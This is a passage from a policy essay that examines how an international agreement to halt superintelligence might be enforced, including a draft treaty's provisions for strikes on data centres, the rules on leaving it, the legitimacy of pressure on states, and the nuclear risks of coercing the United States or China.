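States have since used force against weaker countries for similar reasons. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined in nine days later. Iran was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty then and still is. But *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports that a senior member of parliament now questions what the treaty is for. In late November 2026 the head of the parliament's national security committee said parliament was ready to pass a law on leaving as soon as the country's leaders decided to leave, according to Parlamentskaya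 Gazeta's *Fars* (2026). These may be bargaining threats, but a member that is attacked despite its membership has less reason to keep letting inspectors in.

### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The most detailed recent proposal for enforcement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Members would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and monitor every sizeable group of AI chips.

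The enforcement rules also apply to non-parties. Members would first deny them chips and chipmaking equipment. If there were credible evidence that a country was building superintelligence or was about to, any member could take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate. The member would have to announce what would make it stop, and could not use the action to annex territory or change a government.

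A member could leave after twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Afterwards it would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence, so the ban would in effect still apply to it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. They also mention gentler ways to discourage leaving, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. These seem preferable, since a departing state would lose its computing power without being attacked.

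The draft's limits on force are better than leaving states to improvise, but they would let a single government decide to attack, and the coalition would review the attack only afterwards. The reviewing council would at first consist of the United States and China, so each would help judge its own strikes.

The legal basis for bombing a non-party's data centre is weak too. Scher and colleagues appeal to Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and most international lawyers reject force against a threat that is still developing. Members could agree not to treat such strikes as aggression, but their agreement would not bind a non-party. Only the Security Council could clearly make the strike lawful.

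### When is pressure permissible?

Christiano and Stilz both allow pressure on a state that refuses to join without a good reason. Stilz requires the pressure to serve a morally mandatory aim and have multilateral authorisation. Preventing an AI catastrophe is such an aim, but preserving an American lead is not. A government that applies pressure should also accept the limits it demands of others, because otherwise its motives are hard to trust.

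Pressure must also be proportionate to the danger the particular state creates. A tariff on Kenya for staying out would hurt Kenyan workers and make almost no one safer. Harsher measures also require stronger evidence. A plausible warning is enough to justify demanding reasons or keeping a model off the market, but sanctions that impoverish a population require good evidence of grave danger and a real prospect of working.

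Authorisation matters more as the measures get harsher. Norway needs nobody's permission to ban an unsafe product, but a few rich countries shouldn't decide by themselves to wreck another country's economy. They might overestimate the danger, or use it as an excuse to hold back a competitor.

The target state must also be able to end the pressure by accepting fair terms. These should include a vote on the rules and an option to follow them without joining, as under the Montreal Protocol. Nobody has yet offered the United States such terms, because the institution in the September Call has no charter. Punishing the country for refusing to join would therefore be premature.

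Powerful countries might still enforce the rules only against weak ones. *What if states don't listen?*, an essay addressed to the effective altruism movement, argues that selective enforcement is better than none when the alternative is a global catastrophe. This is reasonable for engineered pathogens, which a laboratory in a small country could make, but much less convincing for frontier AI, because enforcement that spared the United States and China would miss most of the danger. The essay also points out that the United States has lost nearly half of its cases at the World Trade Organization and has generally respected the rulings. But the organisation's appeals court has been unable to hear cases since 2019, because the United States kept blocking new judges.

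### Coercing a nuclear power

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so using force against either to prevent an AI catastrophe could start a nuclear war. Suppose an attack on a Chinese data centre had a 5% chance of starting one that killed a billion people, which amounts to 50 million expected deaths. To save more lives than it took in expectation, the attack would have to lower the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people by more than about 0.6 percentage points. That is about a sixteenth of the risk if the data centre's work had a 10% chance of causing extinction, but more than half of it if the chance were 1%. China could also bring the risk back by rebuilding the data centre underground.

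Someone confident that superintelligence would kill everyone will think these numbers favour an attack. But governments will make very different estimates, and under the draft agreement any one of them could act. The most alarmed government would decide for everyone, even if all the others disagreed. The Chinese government would also have only minutes to judge whether the missiles were aimed at a data centre or were the start of a wider war.

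Scher and colleagues reply that an explicit threat would deter countries, so members would rarely have to carry it out. The threat might deter a country without nuclear weapons, but it would also give that country a reason to acquire them. North Korea's ruling party defended leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty by citing the need to avoid "the miserable fate of Iraq", according to the Acronym Institute. Against China or the United States, the threat would either be a bluff or risk a war that could kill hundreds of millions.

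Other states should not attack a frontier state's data centres to make it join or obey an AI body. Threats against a nuclear power sometimes work, but they risk war. In 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba and got the Soviet Union to remove its missiles without a war. But President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even, and he also secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Other states can still refuse to buy the frontier state's unsafe models or supply its chipmakers, and promise to resume this trade once it lets inspectors in.
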